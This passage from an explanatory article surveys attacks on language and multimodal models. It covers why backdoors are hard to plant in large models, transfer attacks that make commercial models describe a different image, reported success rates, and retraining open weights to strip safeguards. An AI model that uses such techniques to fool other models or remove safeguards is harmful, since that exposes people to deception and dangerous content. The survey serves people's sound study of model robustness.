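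Backdoors aren't necessarily a better preparation for language models. Rando and colleagues list seven difficulties across six areas of research, and only the area of poisoning and backdoors has all seven. In *BadNets*, the attacker wanted one label to appear with one trigger. With a language model, the planted behaviour might be "spread misinformation", which is hard to define, and later stages of training may erase it. A student can retrain an MNIST network in minutes to check the result, but one training run of a leading language model can cost millions of dollars.

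### Where do current multimodal models stand?

Many language models now also accept pictures, so attackers can again work with continuous pixel values. In most of these multimodal models, an image encoder turns the picture into numbers that the language model uses much as it uses text. If a small change to the picture makes the encoder produce the numbers for something else, the language model may describe something that isn't there.

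Keeping a model's weights secret is not enough to protect it from transfer attacks, because an attacker can use other models' encoders. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) adjust one picture, within an L∞ budget, until several public encoders represent it much like a second picture of the attacker's choice. They then ask commercial models with secret weights to describe the adjusted picture. In their examples, the models describe the second picture, although a person still sees the first. They report that their attack consistently beats earlier transfer attacks on both open and closed models.

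*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples of these errors. GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, used through their ordinary websites, all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog. In another picture, they described elephants where a person sees a pizza. These are selected examples, so they show that the attack can work on well-known products but not how often it does.

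Models differ widely in how well they resist attacks. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) tried to make small multimodal models respond to one randomly chosen picture as if it were another. The attack succeeded about 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision at every budget, but more than 45% of the time on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at larger budgets. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) altered both pictures and captions and asked models whether the two matched. One existing attack succeeded 64.7% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 91.1% on LLaVA-Mistral-7B. Small closed models in the GPT-5 series were more robust than those in the GPT-4.1 series, which is some evidence of improvement between generations.

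These figures can't be combined into a ranking, because the studies use different tasks, budgets and definitions of success. They also don't show how much protection secret weights give, since no study compares the same model with its weights known and hidden. Hiding the weights should help somewhat, as the CIFAR-10 results suggest, because an attacker who has them can compute the gradient through the whole model and aim for a particular reply, instead of hoping that a public encoder resembles the real one.

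Attackers with access to the weights can also attack a model without altering its inputs. According to Rando and colleagues, an attacker who only wants harmful information can retrain the model until its safeguards no longer work. Doing this to a road-sign classifier would be pointless, since it would only make the attacker's own copy less accurate, but it is a serious threat when the model contains dangerous information. Keeping the weights secret prevents this tampering but makes independent testing harder. Companies don't always announce updates to closed models, so a researcher whose attack stops working may not be able to tell whether the company has fixed the weakness or only blocked that one attack.
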